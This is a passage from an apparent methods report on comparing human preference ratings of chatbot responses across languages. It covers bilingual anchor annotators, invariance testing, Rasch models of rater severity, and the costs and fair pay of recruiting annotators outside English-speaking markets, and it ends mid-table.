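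Evidence from other fields shows that vignettes can change a result, but not that they improve it. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used ratings of 30 hypothetical people to estimate how often each sample chose extreme and neutral answers, then corrected the participants' ratings of themselves. This correction, which differs from King's recoding, changed the ranking of the samples and how well the ranking predicted outside measures. The participants were rating personalities, and it is easier to write a description that means the same to everyone for a personality than for a chatbot response.

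Researchers can also ask annotators to choose directly between a vignette and the response under study. This gives much the same information as recoding, without ties caused by a coarse scale. Researchers must still assume vignette equivalence, but not response consistency.

### Anchor items and bilingual annotators

Anchor items, such as vignettes, are items that every group rates. They can also be ordinary responses, with no planned order of quality, that researchers use to link the groups' scales in a Rasch model or a similar analysis. Researchers usually translate the items so that every group can rate the same ones, but translation brings its own problems. Bilingual annotators can avoid the need for translation by rating responses in both languages as originally written.

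Suppose that English speakers give a model's English responses an average of 3.6, and Hindi speakers give its Hindi responses an average of 4.0. The Hindi responses may be better or the Hindi speakers more generous. A group of bilinguals rates samples of both and gives the English responses 3.8 and the Hindi ones 3.5. If the bilinguals are right, the Hindi responses are 0.3 worse, so the Hindi speakers must be rating more generously by

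(4.0 − 3.6) − (3.5 − 3.8) = 0.7

The apparent advantage of 0.4 for Hindi has become a disadvantage of 0.3. How generously the bilinguals rate doesn't matter as long as it is the same in both languages, because it cancels when you subtract one language's average from the other's.

That condition may not hold. The studies of bilinguals and of English-language questionnaires described earlier found that people answer differently in different languages. If the bilinguals rate 0.2 higher in English out of habit, the estimate of 0.7 is 0.2 too high. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving bilinguals the guidelines and scale labels in one language throughout and varying only the language of the responses they rate. They could also assign the language of the labels at random and measure its effect.

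Bilinguals may also judge the responses differently from the people they stand for, which is a harder problem. Someone fluent in both Hindi and English is likely to have more education than the average Hindi speaker, and may easily understand a Hindi sentence with English word order, missing a fault that would puzzle someone who speaks only Hindi. Bilinguals who use chatbots in English may instead be used to better answers and mark down Hindi ones that satisfy people who have only seen Hindi answers. In the example, part of the 0.7 would then be a difference between bilingual and monolingual standards.

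Even with perfectly bilingual raters, researchers can't tell whether a group rates more generously or likes the responses more. If monolingual Hindi speakers enjoy the model's Hindi style more than bilinguals do, the calculation treats that enjoyment as generosity. Researchers could check for this by also having small monolingual groups rate a few carefully translated responses. Translated and bilingual anchors have different weaknesses, so similar estimates from the two would support each other.

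Comparing bilinguals' ratings across languages also requires enough ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.2, as in MENLO, 100 independent ratings in each language would estimate the gap between languages to within about 0.33 of a point either way, which is too imprecise to confirm the gap of 0.3 in the example. With 500 ratings in each language, the margin would be about 0.15.

Groups that speak varieties of the same language can share anchors without translation or bilingual annotators. MENLO includes Spanish from Spain and Mexico, Portuguese from Portugal and Brazil, and English from Australia, Britain, India and the United States. Annotators from Mexico and Spain could rate some of the same responses, which would directly show any difference in their strictness. The comparison would work best for factual accuracy, because a Mexican reader may reasonably give European Spanish a lower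 rating for tone.

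## Testing for comparability and correcting ratings afterwards

Many researchers work with preference ratings that someone else collected without vignettes, bilingual annotators or a shared rubric. They can still test whether ratings in two languages are comparable and try to correct them if they aren't. The methods range from a one-line adjustment to models with thousands of parameters, but all assume that something is equal in both groups of raters and give wrong answers when it isn't.

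### Centring and standardising

Centring subtracts an annotator's mean rating from each of their ratings, which removes the shift. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the stretch:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

Researchers can standardise ratings for each annotator or for a whole language. In this invented example, annotators rate five responses from 0 to 100, and the standardised ratings are the same in every row: −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41.

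| Annotators | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Hindi, same opinions but different scale use | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Hindi, same scale use but worse responses | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 14.1 |
| Hindi, same scale use but nearly equal responses | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the Hindi annotators felt the same as the French ones but marked higher and used half the range, so standardising correctly makes the two sets identical. In the third row, the model actually answered worse in Hindi, but standardising erases the 10-point gap. In the last row, standardising makes one-point differences look as large as the French annotators' ten-point differences.

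Standardising ratings by group assumes that the groups rated responses that were equally good on average and equally varied in quality. Within one language, a developer can make this roughly true by assigning responses to annotators at random. Between languages, the developer usually wants to find out whether the responses are equally good, and standardising by language assumes that they are.

Standardising by annotator also needs enough ratings from each person. With a standard deviation of 1.2, as in MENLO, the standard error of an annotator's mean is about 0.19 for 42 ratings and 0.54 for five. An annotator who happened to get five weak responses would look strict, and centring would raise their scores.

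If both groups rated some of the same responses, researchers can calculate the means and standard deviations from those responses alone and apply them to the rest. This keeps the real gap in the third row if the shared responses are equally good in both languages, which is the assumption behind any anchor item.

### Adjusting for response style

Researchers who suspect a particular habit can try to remove only that. They calculate a response-style index *s* for each annotator, such as the share of ratings at the ends of the scale. They then estimate by regression how much ratings rise with the index (β) and subtract that part:

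adjusted rating = *x* − β · (*s* − average *s*)

This assumes that the index measures only habit. Suppose Spanish speakers give a model 4.2 on average, with 40% of their ratings at the ends of the scale, and Polish speakers give it 3.8, with 20% at the ends. If β is 2, the index accounts for 2 · 0.2 = 0.4 of a point, and the adjusted gap is zero. That is correct if Spanish speakers are merely more emphatic. But if the model's Spanish is good enough to deserve its many 5s, the adjustment has removed a real difference, because the index is calculated from the same ratings it is meant to correct.

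An index based on unrelated questions avoids this circularity. However, Smith and colleagues found that a group's acquiescence on one kind of questionnaire barely predicted its acquiescence on another, so an index from a separate survey may not describe how people rate chatbots. Correcting ratings with even a good index can remove real differences along with error, if people who give strong answers also have strong feelings.

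Subtraction is also the wrong correction for extreme responding, which raises the ratings of good responses and lowers those of bad ones. The two annotators with stretches of 1.6 and 0.6 rated a good response 5 and 4, and a bad one 1 and 2. Subtracting a point from the first annotator's ratings makes the two annotators agree on the good response but turns the 1 into a 0, further from the other annotator's 2.

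These problems make style adjustment more useful as a check than as a correction. If adjusting for response style changes the ranking of the languages, neither ranking is reliable.

### Multi-group factor analysis

Factor analysis uses several ratings of the same thing to estimate what they have in common. In questionnaire research, the ratings are one person's answers to several statements. With preference data, they can be one response's scores for several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. For quality *p* of response *i* in language *g*, the model is

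*y*<sub>*pig*</sub> = ν<sub>*pg*</sub> + λ<sub>*pg*</sub> · η<sub>*ig*</sub> + noise

Here η is the response's underlying quality, the intercept ν corresponds to the shift *a*, and the loading λ corresponds to the stretch *b*. Each quality has its own intercept and loading in each language.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the standard tests, which add one restriction at a time:

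1. For configural invariance, the researcher fits the same model in every group with all loadings and intercepts free. It should fit acceptably, with standardised loadings above about 0.3 or 0.4.
2. For metric invariance, the researcher forces the loadings to be equal across groups and checks how much worse the model fits.
3. For scalar invariance, the researcher also forces the intercepts to be equal and checks again.

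The usual measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with one in which the ratings are unrelated. A value near 1 indicates good fit, and an invariance test passes if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01. If the CFI goes from 0.975 to 0.970 and then to 0.940, metric invariance passes and scalar invariance fails. Researchers could then compare how strongly quality is related to, say, response length in the two languages, but they couldn't compare mean quality. Researchers used to rely on a chi-square test of the change in fit, but simulations showed that it was often too strict and sensitive to sample size.

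If scalar invariance fails because of one quality, the researcher can let that quality's intercept differ between groups and keep the others equal. For example, Korean annotators might mark tone more strictly than French annotators but treat accuracy and clarity the same way. This is called partial invariance, and it usually requires at least two qualities with equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient, while a later, more detailed simulation found that it worked under various conditions.

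The formula also shows why these tests often miss a bias that affects all items alike. A group's mean score for a quality is ν + λ · α, where α is the group's mean underlying quality. Suppose that all the loadings are 1 and Hindi annotators generously add half a point to their score for every quality. The model fits just as well if it keeps the intercepts equal and raises α by 0.5, so it passes the scalar test and the Hindi responses appear better. This kind of bias is likely to be the most common, since an annotator who is generous about accuracy will probably be generous about clarity and tone too.

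A good fit can also arise because raters who like a summary overall mark it high on everything. This may be why Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found that ratings of summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality fitted a single factor almost perfectly, with an average CFI of 0.9996. With only four rated qualities, the test also has little ability to detect a bad fit, and another fit measure varied much more across the sources of the summaries.

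### Comparing many languages at once

With 47 language varieties, as in MENLO, there are 1,081 pairs to compare, and at least one intercept will almost certainly differ between some of them. One solution is Bayesian approximate invariance, which allows small differences everywhere by treating the difference between two groups' loadings or intercepts as a draw from a narrow bell curve around zero. Setting its variance to 0.01 means assuming that 95% of the differences are within about 0.2 of zero. Leitgöb and colleagues report that this works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. If a few are large, the method pulls them towards the average and distorts the estimates of parameters that are equal.

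The alignment method assumes instead that most parameters are equal and a few are not. It starts from the configural model, where each group has its own loadings and intercepts. The ratings alone don't determine a group's mean α or the standard deviation *s* of its underlying quality, because other parameters can compensate for any change in them. If λ<sub>0</sub> and ν<sub>0</sub> are a quality's loading and intercept when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, then

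λ = λ<sub>0</sub> / *s* and ν = ν<sub>0</sub> − λ · α

give exactly the same fit. Alignment chooses the α and *s* for each group that leave the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. Its penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so it prefers one large difference to several small ones.

For example, suppose that all loadings are 1 and Hindi responses score higher than French ones by 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for clarity, 0.5 for completeness and 1.5 for tone. The gap in underlying quality could be any of these:

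| Assumed gap in quality | Left over in the intercepts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | 2.37 |
| 1.5 | −1, −1, −1, 0 | 3.00 |

Alignment estimates the gap at 0.5 and treats tone as the exception. If the true gap is 1.5 and Hindi annotators are a point too strict about everything except tone, that estimate is wrong, and no one could detect the error from the ratings alone.

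Leitgöb and colleagues explain that the success of alignment doesn't mainly depend on the percentage of parameters that differ, although a rule of thumb says it works if fewer than 20% differ and the differences are spread across the groups. The method can succeed when half the parameters differ, and it fails whenever a simpler explanation than the true one fits equally well. It can also mislead when countries form clusters, because it treats the largest cluster as the standard. In a dataset with twelve European languages and three Asian ones, any shared European habit of rating politeness would look like the norm and the Asian ratings like exceptions.

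### What follows when scalar invariance fails

Leitgöb and colleagues write that data from large cross-national surveys rarely support full invariance, despite considerable efforts to make the surveys comparable. They give no failure rate. One would be hard to interpret because, according to a 2014 review, only a very small share of comparative studies tested for invariance before comparing groups, though testing has since become more common.

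Researchers disagree about what a failed test means. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, reject the view that it always shows that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They argue that a main cause is that scales with fixed ends limit how much ratings can vary when a group's mean is near one end. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group with a mean of 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, but a group with a mean of 4.8 can't exceed 0.87, because nearly everyone has to answer 5. Ratings with so little variation tend to correlate weakly, which lowers the loadings, so two groups with very different means can fail the test even if they understand the items the same way. *Against the mainstream*, a later article by the same team, concludes that the standard tests are inconclusive when groups' means differ widely.

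Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The dispute is partly about what an index is. Factor analysis assumes that the items reflect one underlying attitude, so they should correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat a value index as the sum of its items, which needn't correlate, just as the prices of bread and milk in a grocery basket needn't move together. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for this approach.

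A similar choice arises with preference ratings. If "helpfulness" is a single impression that influences every score, factor analysis is appropriate. If a developer defines it as the sum of accuracy, clarity and tone, the parts needn't correlate, and a failed test is weak evidence about whether the sum is comparable.

The argument about fixed ends also applies to chatbots. If a model is excellent in English and mediocre in Amharic, the English ratings will crowd together at 5, and the test may fail even if both groups use the scale in the same way. A failed test doesn't prove that annotators in the two languages mean different things by the same rating. Comparing the means would still be a mistake, because the crowding also hides differences among the best English responses. Critics of invariance testing prefer to check whether a measure is related to other national measures as theory predicts,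 but defenders reply that this check already assumes comparable scores.

### Finding single responses that behave differently

Researchers can test individual responses instead of a whole scale, looking for those that one group rates unexpectedly high or low. The technique comes from educational testing, where a question shows "differential item functioning" if students of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. With preference ratings, researchers match annotators from two languages on how high they rate other responses, then compare their ratings of the response being tested. Both groups must have rated the same responses, usually in translation.

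Suppose that 100 French and 100 Hindi speakers rate a response, and the researcher divides them into strict and generous annotators according to their other ratings. The table shows how many gave it at least a 4:

| | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotators | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Generous annotators | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 48% | 52% |

Overall, Hindi speakers seem to like the response slightly more. Among equally generous annotators, they like it much less, and the overall figures hide this because more of the Hindi speakers are generous. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into one odds ratio:

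odds ratio = Σ(*AD*/*N*) / Σ(*BC*/*N*)

At each level, *A* and *B* are the numbers of French annotators who did and didn't give at least a 4, *C* and *D* are the same counts for Hindi annotators, and *N* is the total. Here, the odds that a French annotator gives at least a 4 are 2.67 times those of an equally generous Hindi annotator. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

Logistic regression does the same without dividing people into levels:

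log odds of at least a 4 = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> · *M* + *b*<sub>2</sub> · *G* + *b*<sub>3</sub> · *M* · *G*

*M* is the annotator's mean rating of other responses, used as a measure of generosity, and *G* is 0 for French and 1 for Hindi. If *b*<sub>2</sub> differs from zero but *b*<sub>3</sub> does not, the groups differ by the same amount at every level of generosity. If both differ from zero, the difference between the groups depends on the level of generosity.

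The method assumes that the other responses are a fair basis for matching. Suppose Hindi speakers rate four responses the same as another group does, but rate a fifth two points higher. Their mean is then 0.4 higher, so centring each group's ratings on its mean for all five makes the Hindi speakers' ratings look 1.6 points too high for the fifth response and 0.4 too low for the others. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the most unusual response and matching again. If a bad translation of the whole set makes Hindi speakers rate every response a point lower, matching hides the problem completely.

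Native speakers still need to work out why a response was flagged. If a joke lost its point in translation, the researcher should drop the response, but if the translation is fine and Hindi speakers dislike the advice, dropping it would discard a real preference. Some flags will be due to chance, since testing 1,000 responses at the 5% level produces about 50 flags even if the groups don't differ.

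### Many-facet Rasch models

In symbols, the many-facet Rasch model described in the first section is

log (*P*<sub>*k*</sub> / *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = θ<sub>*n*</sub> − δ<sub>*i*</sub> − ρ<sub>*j*</sub> − τ<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *P*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability of a rating of *k*, θ is the quality of response *n*, δ is the difficulty of item *i* (such as accuracy or clarity), ρ is the severity of annotator *j*, and τ is the threshold between ratings *k* − 1 and *k*. If θ is 1 and δ and τ are 0, an annotator with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give a rating of *k* as a rating of *k* − 1, while an annotator with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either.

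Because the standard model uses the same thresholds for everyone, it misses raters who keep to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater separate thresholds when they reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to English news summaries on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human writers. One of the two had been rated by someone who was both severe and unusually likely to choose scores near the middle of the scale.

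The change in ranking could be a good reason to correct ratings before choosing a model, but the new ranking is uncertain. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source because they could not estimate a single model with a term for the source. Separate models have separate zero points, so comparing the sources depends on an assumption that links their scales, such as that the raters of each source were equally severe on average. The paper calls its results a proof of concept.

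In their 2026 study of hate speech ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol set the zero point by anchoring. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the ten questions at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the severities and thresholds of nine language models that had rated the same comments. All nine models were less severe than the median human, which here means they called comments hateful more readily.

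A single severity can be misleading if it depends on the content, so they added a term for each combination of rater and target group:

log odds = θ<sub>*n*</sub> − δ<sub>*i*</sub> − ρ<sub>*j*</sub> − τ<sub>*k*</sub> − β<sub>*jm*</sub>

For rater *j* and comments about group *m*, β measures how much more or less severely the rater judges those comments than comments in general. It differed significantly from zero for 82 of the 126 combinations of rater and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. With ratings from several languages, the same term could show whether Hindi-speaking annotators are strict about everything or only about certain things, such as blunt responses.

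Another problem was that the language models' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the rating between them is never the most likely answer, so the scale has more ratings than the raters can use. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. As with agreement within one language, a high alpha didn't show that the scale was working.

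The study compared humans with language models, and its comments are largely in English, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how language groups differ. Anchoring also makes the human scale the standard. If a developer anchored Hindi ratings to a scale built from English speakers' ratings, any difference in taste would count as severity or a deviation from the English standard.

The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe on everything they rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that relax these assumptions, including models that estimate each rater's consistency separately. These extensions fit real annotators better but estimate more quantities, so they need more ratings per person.

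### Why the ratings must be connected

As the first section explained, severity can't be separated from quality if each language group rates only responses in its own language. Adding 1 to the quality of every Hindi response and 1 to the severity of every Hindi speaker leaves θ − ρ unchanged, so the model predicts the same ratings. Separating the two requires responses that both groups rated or annotators who rated both sets of responses.

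The connection between raters can be indirect. If Anna and Bilal both rated one response, and Bilal and Chitra both rated another, the model can compare Anna with Chitra. Each rater therefore needs to score only a few responses. In *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, each rater scored six candidates, but each candidate had ten raters, and the researchers planned the overlap in advance.

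Without such a plan, even large datasets can split into disconnected subsets. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for doctors, and the full set was connected. When the researchers analysed only two sittings at a time, one pair of sittings was connected, but another split into 19 subsets, so examiners in different subsets could not be compared.

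Linking two languages through only a few shared responses is also risky. If a single translated response links Hindi and French, and Hindi speakers happen to like it one unit more than French speakers do, the model overestimates the leniency of all Hindi speakers by one unit. If there are ten shared responses and only one has this problem, the error falls to about a tenth of a unit.

Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, used simulations to estimate how many raters and tasks two tests must share to be linked accurately. In the simulations, raters scored examinees on several tasks in each test. Uto counted a link as accurate if its error was no larger than the error expected when the two tests don't differ.

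| Examinees | Share of possible ratings missing | Shared raters plus shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | About 6 |
| 1,000 | 80% | About 10 |
| 1,000 | 90% | About 12 |

An older rule of thumb is to use at least five shared raters and five shared tasks, but Uto notes that its author did not justify it. When about half of the shared raters and tasks changed slightly between the tests, accurate linking required one or two more.

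Multilingual preference data would probably need much more overlap than this. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 6,400 annotators and at most five per comparison, so over 99.9% of the possible judgements are missing. The shared raters would be bilingual and the shared tasks would be translations, and both could easily vary between languages by more than the small changes Uto simulated.

### Whether public datasets have enough overlap

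No public multilingual preference dataset has been shown to have enough overlap for a Rasch model that compares annotators' severity across languages. The ones described earlier have different shortcomings:

| Dataset | What could connect the groups | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The 21 language models | People rated answers to their own prompts, and nearly all the text is in English |
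| MENLO | Prompt templates | Each language variety has its own responses |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | No documented overlap between languages | Separate prompts and responses in each language |
| Five-country survey by YouGov | The same translated responses | People made choices, which contain no severity to estimate |

PRISM could still support a weaker analysis that estimates one quality score for each language model instead of each answer, which would connect nearly all the raters. But this assumes that a model answers everyone's prompts equally well, even though people in different regions asked about different subjects. The English offensiveness ratings collected by Davani and colleagues are better suited, because people from every region rated each comment. They could show whether regions differ in severity when everyone reads English, but not whether the same is true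 of preferences for chatbot responses in other languages.

Checking a dataset for connections is easy if it includes annotator identifiers. The researcher draws a line between each annotator and each response they rated, then counts the separate clusters. If there is more than one, some annotators' severities can't be compared. Even a single cluster may have too few links between languages, so the researcher should also count the annotators and responses that link the languages.

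Before collecting ratings for a new dataset, developers can plan which language varieties will share bilingual annotators. MENLO's 47 varieties form 1,081 pairs, but 46 links are enough if one variety of English is linked to each of the others. However, an error in any link then affects every comparison that passes through it.

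## Recruiting qualified annotators outside English-speaking markets and what it costs

A developer can use shared responses and bilingual annotators to link two languages' ratings only if it can find and afford enough qualified people. An hour of an annotator's time probably often costs less outside English-speaking markets, since wages in many of those markets are lower. Each usable rating can still cost more, because the developer has to spread the costs of screening, translation and supervision over fewer ratings.

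### Pay per hour

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with help from language models, paid workers in the United States and Britain $12 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended and about 1.6 times the US minimum wage. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour (about $11 at the time) wherever they lived.

Some teams working in other languages report higher pay. The Chinese and Arabic annotators for *CARE* earned $18 an hour, as did the 50 students who labelled and translated text in seven languages for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia. Annotators for *MPR-GUI* (2025), a multilingual test of models that operate graphical interfaces, earned $15 on average.

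These figures mostly show that students and trained specialists cost more than crowdworkers. The SEA-SafeguardBench paper describes $18 as higher than usual. CARE's rate may not come from a foreign market. Its Chinese and Arabic annotators were university students, and the paper compares their pay with the US federal minimum wage, so they may well have been living in the United States.

Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer3's two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, have different pay policies. Scale AI takes into account the project, the skills it requires and regional living costs, while Translated pays its active annotators at least their local minimum wage. They give no actual rates, but both policies allow much lower pay in poor countries than in rich ones.

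*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers often omitted both pay and annotators' language proficiency, which are both needed to compare costs across languages. Some recent datasets provide more detail. *DRISHTIKON* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of Indian culture, lists the number of annotators and their average hourly pay for each language or state. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, the researchers paid annotators their own institution's consultant rates, which depend on the country and the consultant's level.

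### From an hour's pay to a usable rating

A developer pays for screening, training and supervision as well as rating time. Whitehouse and colleagues screened more than 1,000 annotators for MENLO. Candidates from a vendor had to prove their identity and location and pass both a language test and a quiz on the guidelines. They then took practice tests on all four quality dimensions, with a pass mark of 80%. The team also hired an expert for 43 of the 47 language varieties, after a half-hour language interview, and trained these experts separately. During annotation, it held two or three question sessions a week for the experts and one for the vendor's annotators, and compared the two groups' ratings to find errors.

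A simple formula separates these costs:

cost per usable rating = *w* / (*n* · *q*) + *S* / *m* + *F* / *N*

Here *w* is hourly pay, *n* is the number of ratings per hour and *q* is the share of ratings that pass quality checks. *S* is the cost of finding one acceptable annotator, who gives *m* usable ratings. *F* is the cost of preparing a language before rating begins, such as translated guidelines and a language lead, and *N* is the number of usable ratings in that language.

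In this invented example, annotators give ten ratings an hour and 50 usable ratings each, and screening a candidate costs $10:

| | English | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $15 | $8 | $8 |
| Share of ratings that are usable | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Candidates who pass | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| Fixed cost of the language | $2,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Usable ratings collected | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
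| Pay per usable rating | $1.58 | $0.89 | $0.89 |
| Screening per usable rating | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Fixed cost per usable rating | $0.10 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| **Total** | **$2.08** | **$1.69** | **$3.49** |

Ratings in Hindi cost less than ratings in English, and ratings in Amharic cost two thirds more, although Hindi and Amharic annotators earn the same. Each rating costs more when few annotators are available and few ratings are ordered. Collecting 20,000 Amharic ratings would lower the cost to $2.29 each, but it would take 400 qualified annotators, which means screening 2,000 candidates if one in five qualifies.

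PRISM avoided most of these costs by working in English, which kept its ratings cheap. Participants took 70 minutes on average, so pay for 1,500 of them comes to about £15,750, or 23 pence for each of the 68,371 scored responses. This leaves out the platform's fees and the researchers' time, which must have been considerable. Prolific's workers outside the United States and Britain are mostly in Europe and North America, and a few countries dominate each continent. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a separate study in each of the 33 countries where they found more than one eligible worker, with quotas to give the world's regions similar numbers of participants. Quotas can stop Polish workers from filling all the European places, but a country with only two eligible workers can still supply at most two annotators.

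### Who is in a small pool

Cui, Huang and Adel (2025) note in their survey of annotation bias, *Bias in, Bias out*, that annotators often differ demographically from the community whose text they label. A shortage of qualified annotators makes this worse, because developers recruit those who are easiest to find. These recruits tend to speak English and have degrees, and many probably live in large cities or abroad.

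SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators all studied at a top university that requires an English test for admission. Annotators for DRISHTIKON and MPR-GUI needed at least a bachelor's degree. MPR-GUI's language leads also qualified through certificates such as TOEFL, HSK and JLPT. These test English, Chinese and Japanese as foreign languages, so a lead need not have been a native speaker. MENLO's practice tests used English examples, so someone who speaks only Gujarati could hardly pass them. PRISM's participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer, which keeps the device constant but excludes people who only have a phone, a group that is larger in some countries than in others.

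HelpSteer3's table of annotator locations suggests how many annotators may have been expatriates. About 11% of the annotators for its multilingual part were in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, although none of that part's 13 languages is English. The table lists nobody in Russia, although 6% of the comparisons are in Russian, unless the 1.3% listed under Serbia's country code were actually in Russia.

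CARE's Japanese annotators had experience abroad too, and the team asked international students to write questions about social norms and everyday customs. This was sensible, since people who have lived abroad notice customs that others take for granted. Experience abroad is less clearly an advantage for rating answers, because someone who has spent years away may accept an answer about Japanese etiquette that would irritate someone who never left Japan.

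Collecting more ratings from the same pool doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool. Suppose one adult in ten in a country is a graduate, and 60% of graduates but only 45% of other adults prefer a new model to an old one. The new model's true win rate is 46.5%, so most adults prefer the old one. In a pool where nine annotators in ten are graduates, the new model wins 58.5% of the time. If a second country's pool is more balanced, the resulting gap between the countries will look like a cultural difference.

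Weighting can correct this only if the pool contains some people of each kind, and it reduces the effective sample size. Of the 110 annotators in that pool, 11 are not graduates, and they must represent 90% of the population. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 110 annotators then give only about as much precision as 14 equally weighted ones.

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's American participants to simulate letting only one group, such as men, choose a model. People outside the group tended to be less satisfied with the choice.

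### What counts as fair pay

Pay also affects who joins. A single worldwide rate, as in PRISM, gives people equal pay for equal work. But £9 buys much more in Nairobi than in London, so the same rate may attract professionals in Nairobi and students in London. Rates tied to local wages can give people more similar incentives. For example, a developer who pays 1.6 times the minimum wage in the United States could pay the same multiple everywhere, and might then recruit similar kinds of people. But where the minimum wage is $1 an hour, annotators would earn $1.60 for work that pays an American about $12. That is hard to call fair, and a local minimum wage may not be enough to live on.

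The pay rate that makes samples most alike may therefore not be fair. A better approach is to pay at least a living wage everywhere and use quotas for education and occupation to keep the samples similar. Cost is a weak objection to this in the languages where annotation is most expensive. In the example above, raising Amharic pay from $8 to $15 an hour increases the cost of a usable rating by only 22%, from $3.49 to $4.27, because pay is a quarter of the original cost.

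Unpaid time matters as well as the rate. SEA-SafeguardBench paid everyone for a trial round of ten samples, including those who failed it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* raised the payment if a task took longer than estimated. Both practices are even more important outside English-speaking markets. If only one candidate in five passes, an unpaid test leaves four people with nothing for their time. Annotators who have to justify their choices in a second language will also need more time than an estimate based on native speakers allows.

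Translated restricts new sign-ups so that its annotators face less competition and spend less unpaid time looking for jobs. This is good for those already on the platform, but it probably also gives researchers a smaller pool to recruit from.

### Different vendors and very small teams

A vendor good at finding English-speaking programmers may have few Korean annotators, so a developer may hire a second vendor for other languages. HelpSteer3 changed vendors in this way, which is one reason nobody can tell whether its milder multilingual preferences come from language or from annotator training. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving annotators in every language the same tests. The English examples in those tests helped keep the standard constant but also narrowed the pool of annotators. Translating the examples would let more people qualify, but it could make the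 test harder in some languages than in others.

The scarcity of qualified annotators also means that fewer people judge each response. The main ratings for CARE came from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. The two Arab annotators supplied the main ratings for roughly 7,000 responses, nine for each of about 800 questions. To check the ratings, the researchers recruited nine more annotators (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese), who each rated the responses to 75 questions.

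Krippendorff's alpha between the original and additional annotators was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. These figures are high, but the Arabic one depends on a single additional annotator, and agreement among three people can't show whether Moroccans and Iraqis would agree about Arab culture. The researchers also left out highly controversial topics, on which people would have disagreed more.

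Other teams are just as small. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) describes human judgements as expensive and slow to collect, which is one reason developers use LLM judges. Its own human study had 20 annotators for 12 languages. GENDIS had three per country, which it acknowledges is too few to show whether disagreements stem from the annotators' backgrounds. It also describes those backgrounds only by country team, because more detail could have identified individuals. A small pool therefore makes selection effects harder to avoid and to document.

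### How many annotators a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model's win rate over the old one differs between Hindi and French. If the difference is *d* and both rates are near 50%, the number of independent comparisons needed in each language is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.5 / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of five percentage points, *n* is about 1,570. Larger differences take fewer comparisons, and the 14-point gap between India and Brazil in *PLURAL* would take about 200.

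Comparisons by the same person are not independent, however. An annotator who likes long answers will favour the wordier model again and again. The intra-annotator correlation ρ measures how much more alike two judgements by one annotator are than two judgements by different people. If each annotator makes *m* comparisons, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

With 50 comparisons per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the developer needs about 5,400 comparisons, or some 110 annotators, in each language. The 0.05 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.01 would require about 47 annotators and one of 0.10 about 185, so a developer should estimate the correlation in a pilot study.

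Having each person do more work saves surprisingly few annotators:

| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators per language | Comparisons per language |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 154 | 3,060 |
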